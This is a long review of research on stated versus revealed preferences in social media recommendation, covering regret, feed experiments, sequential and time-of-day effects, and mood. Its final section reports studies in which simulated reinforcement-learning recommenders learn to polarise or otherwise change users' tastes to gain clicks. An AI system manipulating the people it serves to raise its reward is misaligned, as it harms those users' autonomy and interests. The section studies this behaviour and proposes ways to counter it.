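People can describe a whole feed, instead of judging one post at a time, when they have more time to think. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) tried this with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24.

Each person had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react naturally. Four posts came from higher-quality sources, such as established news outlets, fact-checkers and science magazines, and four from unreliable, conspiratorial or highly partisan ones. Each person then divided ten coins among eight new posts of the same types, giving more to the kinds of post that belonged in an ideal feed. People gave significantly more coins to the higher-quality posts, but their reactions showed no such preference.

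Kim and colleagues counted a gap if someone reacted to a low-quality post but gave that type of post one coin or none. Of the 38 otherwise eligible people, 34 had a gap, but the test is easy to meet. Someone who valued all eight types equally would have to give six of them a single coin, so one reaction to a low-quality post could count as a gap. The researchers excluded the four people without a gap because they wanted to learn how people explain gaps, so their results don't show how common gaps are.

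In the interviews, each participant chose one of three imaginary users, such as a cautious 18-year-old with no party affiliation, named the values that should guide that person's feed, and built the feed from 15 posts. Kim and colleagues then showed the same posts ranked by their engagement on Facebook. The curated feeds resembled this ranking even less than randomly ordered feeds did, and they put more trustworthy sources at the top.

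Most of the discussion was about balance and accuracy. Eleven people mentioned trustworthiness as a value, while only five mentioned entertainment. Some faced conflicts, such as whether to keep an accurate post that would set the two parties against each other. When asked why an engagement-based feed looked so different, participants said that controversy attracts reactions, that platforms make money from attention, and that the most opinionated users react most often. One recalled that liking a single conspiracy post had brought many similar ones.

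Four participants built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two of them deliberately thought like a company trying to keep people on its site. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but couldn't tell which sources were reliable, so they ended up favouring posts that grabbed attention.

Unlike the re-ranked Twitter feeds, the curated feeds were about as politically varied as the engagement ranking. People may be more even-handed when they choose for a stranger. Kim and colleagues used imaginary users so that participants would feel less pressure to make themselves look good, but this also meant that nobody was choosing what they would have to read. The engagement ranking also came from other Facebook users' reactions, so only the one-minute test compares a person's behaviour with their own stated wishes.

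### Regret and self-control

People can enjoy every video in a session and still wish they had stopped sooner. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 people, mostly students, for a week and surveyed them about 1,445 social media sessions. The gap between how long people had meant to spend and how long they felt they had spent predicted regret about twice as strongly as the session's length did, with standardised coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36. In a model that included both, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18.

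By this evidence, a planned hour with friends' posts may cause less regret than a planned five minutes that turned into twenty. But people reported both their regret and the gap between planned and actual time, and someone who regrets a session may afterwards remember having planned a shorter one. Asking people for their plans before they open the app would be a stronger test.

People also regretted sessions more if they had just been using a productivity app. That fits the two-selves model, in which people lose more by scrolling when the alternative is more valuable.

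Ahmed and colleagues review earlier studies with similar findings. Lukoff and colleagues sampled 86,402 sessions of app use and found that length predicted neither how meaningful nor how problematic a session felt. Whether people had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit mattered more. Cho and colleagues found that people rarely regretted messaging or posting, but often regretted scrolling through feeds and recommendations. A feed that learns mainly from passive scrolling therefore learns from the activity that people endorse least.

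Regret is self-reported, but a randomised experiment in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) let people act on it by setting limits on their own future screen time. People content with their scrolling would have little reason to set strict limits, so a large drop in use would suggest that participants had been scrolling more than they wanted. Use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, according to REDEF's *Economists know how to break your phone addiction*. The effects of temporary incentives to cut down also lasted after the incentives ended, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit.

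Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or about 48 minutes a day. The limits removed a little under half of that. Participants also said they were less likely to lose sleep or to use their phones to procrastinate, according to Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real*.

This is some of the best evidence that people don't endorse all of their own behaviour, because it relies on choices with real consequences as well as survey answers. But the 31% depends on the model and on treating the choice made in advance as the one that counts. It also implies that people would choose more than two-thirds of their use in advance. The figure measures time spent, not which posts people want to see. Ruth, for example, might want to spend 48 fewer minutes a day on the same videos.

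### Changing the feed and asking people about it

If people dislike part of what engagement selects, a different ranking should please them more. Recent field experiments give mixed results.

A team led by William Brady tested three feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build them. For eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election, 2,000 users saw an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, or one that ranked toxic posts and very frequent posters lower. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. After the election, people with the less toxic feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based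 feed.

Yet the engagement-based feed didn't significantly change how often people posted, liked or shared, so comparing likes would not have clearly shown which feed people said they enjoyed more. The university reports this difference in enjoyment only for the period after the election, and Bluesky's users lean left, so the result may not apply to quieter times or other networks.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer test. A browser extension changed the posts people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers. The researchers assigned 9,386 people to ordinary feeds or one of five alternatives for up to six months. Some alternatives promoted constructive posts, one added news from reliable outlets, and one showed posts that challenged political stereotypes.

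Averaged over the five alternatives, hostility between supporters of different parties fell by about 0.03 SD. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. People's reported experiences worsened slightly, by 0.038 SD. The added news and the challenges to stereotypes accounted for most of that decline, with effects of −0.068 and −0.064 SD. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones didn't significantly worsen people's experiences.

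Feeds that researchers designed to be good for society were therefore not always better for the people reading them. But the measure of experience combined four questions about whether, in the previous two weeks, people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. None of the questions was about whether people wanted the feed they had. Someone who reads more news may see more that she considers bad for the world and still be glad to know about it.

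Both experiments changed a feed and measured enjoyment or experience. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) measured well-being, which is broader, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on either its algorithmic or its chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on well-being. Switching the other way had no significant effect on well-being either.

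More engagement evidently didn't make people noticeably happier with their lives. This is a weak test of the feed, because seven weeks of better or worse posts might barely affect overall life satisfaction.

### How good is the case for trusting behaviour?

Platforms have good reasons to prefer behaviour to surveys, most obviously that behaviour provides far more data. A platform that ranks thousands of posts for each person could never ask about them all. Stray and colleagues recorded 84 million likes, shares and other engagement events, but only 3,739 people, about 40% of the main sample, completed the final survey. At least 1,500 others still had the extension installed but hadn't answered. A weekly question placed in the feed produced no significant findings, possibly because too few people responded.

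Data that is easier to collect isn't necessarily more accurate. If people linger on political posts they would rather not see, collecting more views won't correct the error of treating that attention as a preference.

Another argument for trusting behaviour is that people give something up when they act, but not when they tell a researcher that they love documentaries. Someone who spends an evening on TikTok gives up other ways of spending it. This argument is strongest for time spent and weakest for one-bit reactions, since a like takes almost no effort and a skip saves time. Even for time spent it has limits, because *Digital Addiction* uses a model to estimate that its participants spent many minutes they wouldn't have chosen in advance. A limit that someone sets on her own use is also behaviour, and it may reveal more about what she wants than the scrolling it prevents.

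A further argument is that behaviour predicts what people will do next, which is true, and the experiment on X supports it. Of the people moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed, 82% used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Three-quarters of all participants had already been using the algorithmic feed and could have switched, but it was the default, so many may never have made a choice. Different kinds of behaviour can also conflict, as return visits and viewing time did in the tests by Zou and colleagues.

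Critics of surveys add that people give answers that suit their self-image, but the evidence is mixed. The participants who curated feeds for strangers put balance and accuracy first, which fits that criticism. But Twitter users asked about their own feeds favoured tweets from their own side, which is not an especially flattering answer. Self-image probably affects answers to abstract questions about values more than quick verdicts on particular tweets, although neither study tested that directly.

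Answers also depend on how researchers collect them. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people preferred a feed built from an interview about their wishes to a baseline feed by 48% to 29%, with the rest neutral. When people used a structured manual method instead, the result was 33% to 28%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An interview may help people work out what they want, or the interviewing system may have collected more detail.

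Finally, the people who answer surveys may not be typical users. Stray and colleagues found no significant differences between participants who dropped out and those who stayed, but everyone in their study had agreed to install software that recorded their feeds, and many removed it within a week. Behavioural data has a similar problem whenever reacting is optional, as with Kuaishou's complaint buttons and the hearts on Meta's chatbot. Skips are the main exception, because everyone who uses a full-screen feed has to move past videos.

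### Likes and skips are mostly untested

Most of this evidence doesn't isolate likes or skips. The experiments on Twitter, Bluesky, Facebook and Reddit compared whole rankings. Twitter's ranking combined ten predicted reactions, so the audit can't show whether likes, replies or lingering brought in the angry tweets. A feed trained only on likes might have shown fewer angry tweets. The studies of regret and self-control measured sessions and minutes, and a person can regret the time she spent even if she stands by every like she gave.

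The one-minute test by Kim and colleagues comes closer, since it compared reactions to posts with the coins people gave to similar posts. But it used a made-up feed and a small group chosen because they had a gap. The Facebook comparison by Agan and colleagues is also direct evidence about reactions but doesn't separate likes from comments.

None of these studies asked people whether they endorsed their skips. Skips could be more trustworthy than watch time, because leaving a video takes an action and staying doesn't. They could also be less trustworthy, because someone who skips after half a second has barely seen the video. A researcher could test this by showing people, in full, a random sample of the videos they had just liked or skipped and asking whether they wanted more like each one.

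## Do the hour, mood and previous item change a reaction?

All three can, but the evidence differs in strength. Experiments that imitate dating apps show that the previous face affects how people judge the next one. Music services predict listeners' behaviour slightly better when they consider the hour, and mood has a small effect on which web pages people read. None of these studies measured swipes on a short-video feed, so it is unclear how well they apply to Ruth's evenings on TikTok.

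### The previous face

In *Love at second sight* (2016), Taubert, Van der Burg and Alais asked 16 female students in Sydney to judge men's profile pictures from a matchmaking site. Each face appeared for 0.3 seconds, the student pressed one key for attractive or another for unattractive, and the next face followed immediately. Everyone judged 30 faces ten times each, in random order.

The students were more likely to call a face attractive if it followed one they generally found attractive. The face two places back had a weaker effect. As a check, the researchers looked at the face that came *next*, which can't influence a judgement already made, and found no significant effect.

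A second experiment, with 16 other women, gives a better estimate of the effect's size. Half of the faces were upside down. When two consecutive faces were the same way up, women called the second one attractive about 9 percentage points more often after an attractive face than after an unattractive one. When one was upright and the other upside down, the gap was 4 points. With so few participants, the true figure for faces the same way up could be from about 5 to 13 points.

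Suppose half of a profile's viewers have just seen an attractive face, the other half have just seen an unattractive one, and 50% of all viewers say yes. If the two groups' yes rates differ by 9 points, the profile would get about 54.5% if it always followed attractive faces and 45.5% if it always followed unattractive ones. In a random order, these differences average out over many viewers, but an app that shows its most popular profiles one after another would keep inflating their scores.

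### Perception or habit?

An attractive face may make the next one look better, or people may tend to repeat their last answer. Turning the faces upside down disrupts perception but leaves the response keys unchanged, and it reduced the effect from 9 points to 4. Taubert and colleagues took this drop as a sign that perception plays a part. They thought habit might explain some of the remaining effect, especially for faces that were hard to classify.

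Huang, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, tried to separate the effect of the previous rating from that of the previous face. Their 25 participants saw each face for three seconds and rated it from 1 to 8. A different group had already rated the same faces. A previous rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a current rating 0.21 standard deviations higher, while a previous face one standard deviation more attractive was associated with a current rating 0.11 standard deviations lower. Seeing an attractive face therefore seemed to make the next man look worse, although giving a high rating seemed to lead to another high rating.

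Ratings were less similar to the previous rating when people answered aloud, which suggests that repeated key presses caused part of the similarity. But consecutive ratings can also be similar because a person's standards drift. Someone who feels generous for five minutes will give several high ratings in a row even if none of them influences the next.

Pegors and colleagues found a similar split in 2015 by alternating questions about attractiveness with questions about hair colour. In *Face familiarity promotes stable identity recognition* (2017), Kok, Taubert and colleagues objected that people who were asked about hair had paid little attention to the faces and later recognised them no better than chance. The faces had also stayed on screen for one to four seconds, perhaps long enough to reverse the effect. In Kok and colleagues' experiments, the previous face mattered most when the current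 one was unfamiliar, as most faces on a dating app are.

Experiments with simpler images suggest that habit isn't the whole explanation. Feigin, Baror and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptual decisions are biased toward relevant prior choices*, had people judge whether a circle was to the left or right of the screen's centre. Earlier answers biased later ones even when people used different keys for the two. Pressing the same keys to report a circle's colour had little effect on later judgements of position.

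In *Reactivation of previous decisions repulsively biases sensory encoding but attractively biases decision-making*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity while 29 people marked where a dot had appeared. The previous answer shifted the brain's response away from itself while people looked at the new dot, and towards itself while they were deciding. Only the shift at the decision stage was related to the bias in their answers. Both sides of the dispute may therefore be partly right, although locating a dot is very different from liking a face.

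For an app, the direction of the effect matters more than its cause, and the direction varies between studies. *Contrast Effects in Sequential Decisions* (Bhargava, 2012) found that people at real speed-dating events were less likely to say yes after meeting an attractive partner. Men accounted for almost all of that effect, whereas Taubert and colleagues tested only women. The Conversation's *Dating apps* describes a 2021 British experiment in which people looked at one face without judging it and then rated another. Their ratings also moved away from the attractiveness of the first face.

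Similarity between items seems to matter too. Alais, Rhodes and Van der Burg, in *Asia Pacific Conference on Vision 2016 Abstracts*, found that judgements of a face shifted towards the previous face only when both were of the same sex. *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness* cites research in which gymnastics judges' scores moved towards the previous gymnast's score if the judges believed that the two gymnasts shared a nationality. By analogy, a good cooking video might improve reactions to the next video if it is also about cooking, but worsen them if it is a gossip clip. A platform could record the previous item and let its model learn the direction of the effect from data, which would be safer than assuming one.

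### More rejections as a session goes on

People also become choosier during a long session. Pronk and Denissen (2020), in *A Rejection Mind-Set*, ran three studies with single heterosexual people aged 18 to 30. On average, the chance of accepting a profile fell by a relative 27% from the first profile to the last, so a 50% chance would become about 37%.

| | Participants | Profiles | Fall in acceptance |
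|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, invented partners | 315 | 45 or 90 | 29% |
| Study 2, real possible matches | 158 | 40 or 45 | 29% |
| Study 3, invented partners | 305 | 50 | 29% for women, not significant for men |

In the first study, acceptance fell steeply over the first 13 pictures and then levelled off. In the second, where a match could lead to real contact, acceptance stayed fairly steady for about 30 pictures before falling faster. Women's chance of a match in that study fell by 70% over the task.

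In the third study, Pronk and Denissen gave each block of ten pictures a similar average attractiveness, yet people became less satisfied with the pictures and more pessimistic about their own chances as they went on. A feed that treated every left swipe as a judgment of the profile alone would rate the later profiles as less appealing.

The number of profiles a person had already rejected predicted the next rejection better than the number they had seen. Once the researchers accounted for past rejections, later profiles were slightly more likely to be accepted, though this result is uncertain because the two counts are so closely related. A habit of repeating the last answer can't easily explain the decline in acceptance, because it should produce runs of acceptances as well as rejections. Disappointment is a better explanation, but people whose standards rise for any other reason will also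 accumulate rejections.

*Polar Similars* also found long runs in data from a working app, where women's longest runs of refusals averaged 37 profiles. The app offered about 15 profiles a day, so such runs lasted for days. They don't show that one refusal caused another, because someone who judges each profile independently and accepts 5% of them has about a 15% chance of refusing the next 37 in a row.

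### The hour of the day

If a person's taste changes with the hour, a single average can be wrong all day. Suppose Ruth likes calm videos 70% of the time at night and 30% of the time by day, and two-thirds of her reactions come at night. The pooled estimate is

(2/3 × 70%) + (1/3 × 30%) = 57%

This estimate is 13 percentage points too low at night and 27 too high by day. If her schedule changed so that only a third of her reactions came at night, the estimate would drop to 43%, and the system would record a change in taste even though her taste had stayed the same.

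Estimating each hour separately would remove this error but leave very little data per hour. Sixty reactions spread over 24 hours average 2.5 per hour, which gives each hourly estimate a typical sampling error of nearly 30 percentage points.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Interest Clock*, describe how Douyin Music, a streaming app from TikTok's owner ByteDance, deals with this problem. For each listener and each hour of the day, the system looks back over 30 days and scores every genre, mood and language:

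score = α × likes + β × finishes − γ × skips − ω × dislikes

Engineers choose the four weights. If every weight were 1 and Ruth had liked 4 calm songs, finished 10, skipped 3 and disliked 1 between 10 and 11 p.m., "calm" would score 10 for that hour (4 + 10 − 3 − 1). The three highest-scoring genres, moods and languages form her profile for the hour.

A user's taste is unlikely to change suddenly between 7:59 and 8:01, so the system blends the profiles for neighbouring hours, weighting them along a bell curve. At 10 p.m., the profiles for 9 and 11 p.m. count 61% as much as the one for 10 p.m., and the profiles for 8 p.m. and midnight count 14% as much.

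A simpler method would give the model the current hour as an input. That works if engineers train the model on a whole day's data in random order. But Douyin Music trains its model continuously, so all the examples from a given hour have the same time stamp, and the model adapts to that hour and forgets the others. Interest Clock avoids this by storing each listener's 24 profiles outside the model's weights.

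In an A/B test that ran for more than a month, the number of days people used the app rose by 0.509%, time in the app by 0.758% and likes by 1.5%. For someone who opens the app on 200 days a year, the increase in days amounts to about one extra day. That is still a large gain by the company's standards, since a typical improvement adds about 0.05% to active days.

Part of that gain may have come from removing a bad input, because the test compared Interest Clock with a model that received the hour directly. *Long-Term Interest Clock* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later compared several versions on the same stored data. It measured how often each model scored a song play that the listener finished above one they didn't.

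| Use of time | Correct rankings |
|---|---|
| None | 66.4% |
| Hour given directly | 66.3% |
| Interest Clock | 67.0% |
| Long-Term Interest Clock | 67.2% |

By this measure, knowing the hour helps a little. The long-term version searches up to 10,000 of a listener's plays from the past year for the 100 most relevant to the candidate song and the time of day. In its own A/B test, active days rose by 0.122% and dislikes fell by 0.683%. Douyin Music has adopted it.

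Zhu, Chen and colleagues also found that sorrowful songs made up a larger share of recommendations between midnight and 8 a.m. than between noon and 8 p.m. However, they counted songs the system recommended, not songs people liked. People listening at 3 a.m. may also have different tastes from those listening at noon, even if nobody's taste changes during the day.

The same doubt applies to *Diurnal fluctuations in musical preference* (Heggli, Stupacher and Vuust, 2021), which used two billion Spotify plays to identify five musical periods: morning, afternoon, evening, night, and late night to early morning. The differences between periods were tiny. Average tempo ranged from 122.3 to 122.8 beats per minute, a difference nobody could hear. The study also didn't track individual listeners.

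Heggli and colleagues then asked 89 people whether a model had assigned their own playlists to the right time of day. They agreed with the model on 63% of all playlists, but on only 35% of those assigned to the late night. Another 176 people rated single songs and showed no consistent preference for hearing them at the predicted time. This suggests that people associate playlists with a time of day more than they do single songs, but likes and skips usually apply to one item.

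Evidence about individuals' habits comes from advertising. *LLaTTE* (2026) describes a model that predicts a person's responses to adverts from their past actions. The model gives extra weight to actions from 24 hours earlier, 48 hours earlier and so on, which suggests that people return to similar interests at similar times. *Time Matters* (2025) describes a model that predicts clicks using both daily or weekly cycles and particular times of day.

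None of these timing studies included a question about whether people regretted what they had watched or heard at night. Participants in the screen-time experiment by Allcott and colleagues reported better sleep, which suggests that some late use is unwanted but doesn't show which late-night likes people would take back.

### Mood

A mood is a diffuse feeling, such as gloom or cheerfulness, that can last for hours or days. Kelly and Sharot (2024), in *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, tested whether mood affects what people choose to read. In one study, 164 people rated their mood before and after browsing the web for 20 minutes a day over five days. In another, 400 people did the same in a single 30-minute session. Software scored the text of the pages they visited for negative language.

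People in a better mood beforehand chose less negative pages, but the effect was very small. A mood one standard deviation better went with pages 0.08 to 0.10 standard deviations less negative, and both estimates were barely statistically significant. After adjusting for starting mood, reading pages one standard deviation more negative predicted a mood 0.04 to 0.09 standard deviations worse afterwards.

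These figures alone can't show cause, since bad news during the day could affect both mood and reading. Kelly and Sharot therefore ran an experiment, and found that changing people's mood affected their browsing and that changing the pages affected their mood. In a further study, giving people information about how pages might make them feel changed what they read and improved their mood.

A recommender could strengthen this loop. If Ruth watches sad videos during a bad week, a system that treats her choices as lasting taste may keep showing her sad videos after she has recovered. But Kelly and Sharot studied whole pages that people chose for themselves, so the size of the effect on a half-second swipe is unknown. A platform would also struggle to correct for the effect, because moods are hard to detect reliably in real time (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025, *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems*).

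Mood and tiredness could also affect people who label training data for a living. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) describes a system that assigns labelling tasks based on workers' mood, fatigue and past accuracy. The system reduced errors in tests with simulated workers, whose performance was assumed to worsen by 2% or 4% when they were fatigued. This shows that such a system could help if tired people make more mistakes, but it doesn't measure how many more they make.

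### A different wish or a weaker moment?

Now suppose Ruth likes celebrity gossip 70% of the time after midnight and 30% of the time by day. She may want something light before bed, or she may be too tired to stop. A model that uses the hour to predict her reactions will estimate 70% in either case and show her more gossip at night. Her likes and active days could rise either way, so a rise wouldn't show whether what she wants had really changed or her self-control had lapsed.

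A model's mathematics can hide the choice to count the effect of the hour as part of a user's preferences. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) makes the chance of a positive reaction depend on the time period, and calls the numbers that produce it the user's "true" preferences. Under that definition, whatever a user tends to like at 1 a.m. is a true preference for that hour.

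Using the hour has an advantage even if her late-night likes are lapses. If two-thirds of her reactions come after midnight, a pooled model would estimate her liking for gossip at 57% and show her too much of it at lunchtime. An hourly model would keep the lapses out of her daytime feed, but would make the feed more tempting at night, when its estimate would be 70%.

A platform could learn more by asking her the next morning about a few of those clips and whether she was glad she had watched them, or by letting her choose at noon what the feed should show after midnight. If she asked for less gossip at night, the platform could use her daytime estimate of 30% around the clock, but if she said gossip helped her unwind, the 70% estimate would be the better guide.

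## Can a recommender earn more likes by changing its user?

A recommender can in principle earn more likes by first showing a user videos that change her taste, even if she dislikes those videos. Simulated recommenders have learned to do this. Experiments on real platforms have found that feeds shift some opinions and habits, but they haven't shown that a feed learned to cause these shifts because they bring in more likes.

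### A detour that pays

Suppose Ruth likes 30% of videos from her own political side (topic A) and 10% of videos from the other side (topic B). One video from the other side annoys her so much that from then on she likes 50% of her own side's videos. Over ten videos, a feed that always shows A gets 10 × 0.3 = 3.0 likes on average. A feed that shows B once and then A nine times gets 0.1 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.6. Showing B first loses an average of 0.2 likes on the first video and gains 0.2 on every later one, so the second feed is ahead from the third video onwards.

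If Ruth never stops watching, the comparison depends on the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a like on the next video counts compared with a like now. Always showing A is worth 0.3 / (1 − γ), and starting with B is worth 0.1 + 0.5γ / (1 − γ). Starting with B is worth more when γ is above 0.5.

A system that looks only one step ahead compares 0.3 with 0.1 and always picks A, except when it explores. If it shows Ruth a B video as exploration, her liking for A would rise just as much. The change is a *planned* effect if the policy shows B because that raises later rewards, and an *unplanned* one otherwise. Her record is the same in both cases, probably a skip followed by more likes than before. It would look much the same if the feed had become better at finding videos she already liked.

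### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) calls the planned effect *user tampering*. The paper analyses it with a causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to show how a system's decisions affect its reward. The system has only a record of what it recommended and what the user clicked. In the paper's example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The diagram therefore needs a hidden variable for each person's real interests and opinions.

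The route that designers intend is:

recommendation → click record → reward

But the hidden variable adds a longer one:

recommendation → user's opinions → later click record → later reward

User tampering is *learnable* if the system can affect the user's opinions and would earn more likes by doing so. The system *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations didn't affect later preferences. Without that effect, showing Ruth a B video wouldn't change how much she likes A, so the feed would learn to always show A. A feed that learns to show B first is therefore exploiting user tampering.

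Researchers had already proposed fixes for a similar problem, in which a system tampers with its own reward function, for example so that a skip counts as a like. In user tampering, the system changes the user instead of the reward function. Kasirzadeh and Evans explain that most of the proposed fixes work only if the hidden variable doesn't affect the record the system learns from. A feed can't meet that condition, because its hidden variable is what people think, and clicks are useful only if they depend on it.

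The platform could adapt one fix by estimating Ruth's tastes at the start and rewarding the feed for the likes this estimate predicts, instead of the likes she gives. The detour would then score 0.1 + 9 × 0.3 = 2.8, less than the 3.0 for always showing A. But if Ruth became interested in gardening on her own, the platform would still reward the feed as if she weren't.

### The polarisation simulation

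Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested whether an algorithm would find the detour by itself. Their simulated recommender made 30 recommendations per session, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and received a reward of 1 for every click. The five types of user differed in how often they initially clicked on each source. The strong left-wing user clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. The moderate left-wing user clicked on 30% of left-wing, 25% of centrist and 10% of right-wing posts. The centrist clicked on 40% of centrist posts and 20% of the others. Two right-wing types mirrored the left-wing ones.

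Each post from the opposing side multiplied a left- or right-wing user's chance of clicking on her own side's posts by a factor averaging more than 1, with the chance capped at 75%. If the factor were 1.25, three right-wing posts would raise the strong left-wing user's chance from 40% to the cap. Showing her those three posts and then 27 left-wing ones would earn about 21 clicks, compared with 12 for 30 left-wing posts.

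The researchers trained the recommender with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the total future reward of each choice in each situation, using a discount factor of 0.999. With left-wing users, the trained policy showed left-wing and centrist posts for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed the user's leaning. It then showed mainly right-wing posts for about a quarter of the session, although these users seldom clicked on them, and mainly left-wing posts in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same strategy on four types of user that were not included in training. Of the original five types, it used a polarising strategy on all but the centrist.

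Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarisation effect into their simulated users, which invites the objection that the result is no evidence about real people. They reply that they wanted to find out what an algorithm does when such an effect exists, and that they based theirs on field research in which exposure to opposing views sometimes increased polarisation. They acknowledge that their version is greatly simplified. Their reply is partly convincing, since nobody programmed the three-stage strategy. But the strategy earns extra likes only if the effect is large and lasting. If Ruth's annoyance wore off after one video, the strategy would earn 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 likes over two videos, the same as two A videos.

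A simpler recommender picked its first ten posts at random, then stuck with the source that had done best, and earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as evidence that a system can do well without exploiting tampering. However, about three of the ten random posts would have come from the opposing side, which may have been enough to polarise people by accident.

### When one-step training isn't enough

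Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that training a system to look only one step ahead can fail to stop it from changing its users for a later gain. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their term for a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. A feed can cause one by changing what people like, or by driving some people away, leaving an audience that is easier to predict.

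One experiment used a small game in which cooperating loses a player 0.5 points in the current round and adds 1 point in the next. A system trained only on the current round should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. The experiment then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a system in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with versions of the best fifth. Many of these systems learned to cooperate, although each copy still trained only on the current round. Copies that cooperated gained the extra point in the next round, so they were less likely to be replaced.

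A company could make the same mistake with A/B tests. Suppose it trains every model to predict only the next reaction but keeps whichever version earns the most likes over a month. If one version happens to change users in a way that leads to more likes later, the monthly comparison will favour it, even though no model was trained to increase later likes.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing readers an article increased their interest in that type of article, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training made the system's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually dominated the site.

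Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which regularly moves each copy to a different group of users, so a copy that changes its users doesn't collect the later reward. This worked well in the game but not on the simulated news site. Removing the incentive also doesn't prevent a system from changing its users by accident. They wouldn't want to prevent every change anyway, since good arguments and evidence also change people's minds.

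### Penalising changes in taste

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose predicting how a new recommender would change people's tastes before releasing it. They train a model on records of what people saw and chose to learn how tastes develop. They then use the model to simulate how the same people's tastes would develop under the new recommender.

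To decide which changes are suspicious, the researchers compare the person's predicted tastes with her tastes at the start and with the tastes she would develop if the feed chose items at random. They call the shifts that occur under a random feed "natural". During training, the recommender earns points, weighted equally, for items that suit her current tastes, her starting tastes, and the tastes she would develop under a random feed. The researchers tested this on simulated users.

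| Value of the chosen items, judged by | One step ahead | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Tastes at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender earned 31% more engagement than the one-step version, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. The penalty largely fixed this but reduced engagement by 30%. When the researchers trained the recommender on the model's predictions instead of the simulated users, the penalty reduced engagement by 14%. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but few companies would consider it so.

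The users' choices were easier to predict in one region of taste, which gave the recommender an incentive to push them there. The method also requires assuming a formula for how tastes lead to choices. With real people, researchers could check the choices predicted from the estimated tastes, but not the tastes themselves.

The penalty would hardly help in Ruth's case. Judged by her original taste, the detour is worth 2.8 likes, only slightly less than the 3.0 from always showing A, because it strengthens a taste she already had. If the system adds this value, multiplied by a weight, to the likes she actually gives, it will still choose the detour unless the weight is above 8. A random feed would also soon show her a B video, so the method would treat the change in her taste as natural.

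### Which changes are legitimate?

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask whose judgement should count when a system can change the person who judges it. In one example, a man would rate his first conspiracy video at −100, but watching it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who would rate each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings, as he gives them, will convert him if it plans at least three videos ahead.

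They prove a more general result for cases with one possible, irreversible change. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. For Ruth, those averages are 0.5 after the change and 0.3 without it.

A recommender that plans further ahead sometimes behaves better than one with a shorter horizon. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but loses the viewer's trust later, and avoiding it was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

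The researchers compare eight possible goals for a system and find that each one either encourages unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious. The table applies five of these goals to Ruth.

| Goal | Choice for Ruth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Highest ratings as she gives them | B first | Rewards changing her |
| Highest ratings by her final taste | B first | Ignores any objections she had at the start |
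| Highest ratings by her starting taste | A every time | Can lock in tastes she would have outgrown |
| Highest next rating | A every time | Can favour clickbait |
| No worse than having no system, by any taste she could have, and no option better by all of them | A every time | Often permits only doing nothing |

In the last row, Ruth prefers A to B both before and after the change, so she would not choose to see the B video at either point. The detour raises the score only because she becomes a more generous rater.

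The same numbers can also describe influence that few people would object to. Suppose that A is cricket matches and B is a dull explanation of the rules. Ruth usually skips such explanations, but watching one raises her liking for matches from 30% to 50%. Carroll and colleagues say of their own examples that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look acceptable. A rule that considers only ratings must therefore forbid both the cricket lesson and the political provocation or allow both. To distinguish them, someone would have to consider how the change happened, such as whether the video informed Ruth or provoked her, and whether she would accept the change if she knew what the feed was doing.

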